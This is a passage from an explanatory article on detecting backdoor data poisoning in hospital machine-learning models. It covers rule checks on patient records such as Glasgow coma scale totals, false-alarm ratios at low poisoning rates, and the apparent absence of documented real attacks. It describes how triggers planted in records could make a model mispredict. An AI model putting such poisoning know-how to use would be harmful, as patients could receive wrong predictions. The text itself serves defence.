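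In *Knowledge of Glasgow coma scale by air-rescue physicians*, more than a third of the Swiss doctors studied scored the scale imprecisely, and some of them reached the correct total from incorrect parts. A defender needs to know how often the parts in a record don't add up to the recorded total. The study's error rate doesn't measure this, because incorrect parts can still add up to that total.

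The benchmark's own processing can also produce values that break the rules. The mean pressure it keeps for an hour might come from a later measurement than the systolic pressure, and filled-in scores can be out of date. If a nurse records all four coma scores at 8:00 but only the movement score at 10:00, the filled table combines the new movement score with the old total.

A defender can avoid most of these false alarms by running the rules on the original timed measurements, before filling in missing values. Comparing pressures only when they come from the same device also helps. The rate of remaining violations in trusted records is then the false-positive rate.

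### Ten false alarms for every poisoned record

Even a fairly accurate check gives mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of 10,000 records and the defender's check catches half of the poisoned ones, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The check finds 50 of the 100 poisoned records and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, or about ten clean records for each poisoned one. In general,

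$$\frac{\text{clean records flagged}}{\text{poisoned records flagged}} = \frac{(1-e)\,f}{e\,s}$$

where e is the poisoning rate, f is the false-positive rate and s is the share of poisoned records that the check catches. The same check gives very different results as e changes.

| Share of records with the trigger | Clean records flagged for each poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 9.9 |
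| 0.4% | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is closer to test time, when an attacker may alter only a few patients' records in a year. Staff who receive a thousand false alarms for each real one will soon stop reading them. Many laboratories already take no action on some of their delta-check alerts. In the 2017 study, laboratories acted on 86% of potassium alerts but only 47% of glucose alerts.

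A defender could flag only the records that fail two such checks. If the checks make independent errors, the false-positive rate falls to 0.25%, and at a 1% poisoning rate there is about one false alarm for each poisoned record found. But the pair catches only a quarter of the poisoned records. This may be worthwhile at training time, because a few confirmed cases can reveal the trigger, which the defender can then search for directly. At test time, each missed record could lead to a wrong prediction for a patient.

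### Has anyone poisoned a hospital's data?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone planting a backdoor in a hospital model by poisoning its data. The published attacks on patient records are experiments or projections. The errors that laboratories document, such as mislabelled tubes and contaminated samples, are accidents.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A backdoored model performs normally on clean records, and most routine checks would miss a subtle trigger. The commercial cloud service that Tajalli and colleagues tested gave no warning about poisoned tables. A hospital might also prefer not to publicise an attack. No one appears to have searched hospital datasets systematically for backdoors, so there is no reliable estimate of how common they are.

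Attacks are probably rare, which also affects how a hospital should interpret an alarm about a whole dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 hospital dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a group test detects 90% of poisoned datasets and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the test's alarms would then come from poisoned datasets. A hospital that gets an alarm should therefore look for a faulty device, a change in how staff record data or an unusual group of patients before it suspects an attacker.
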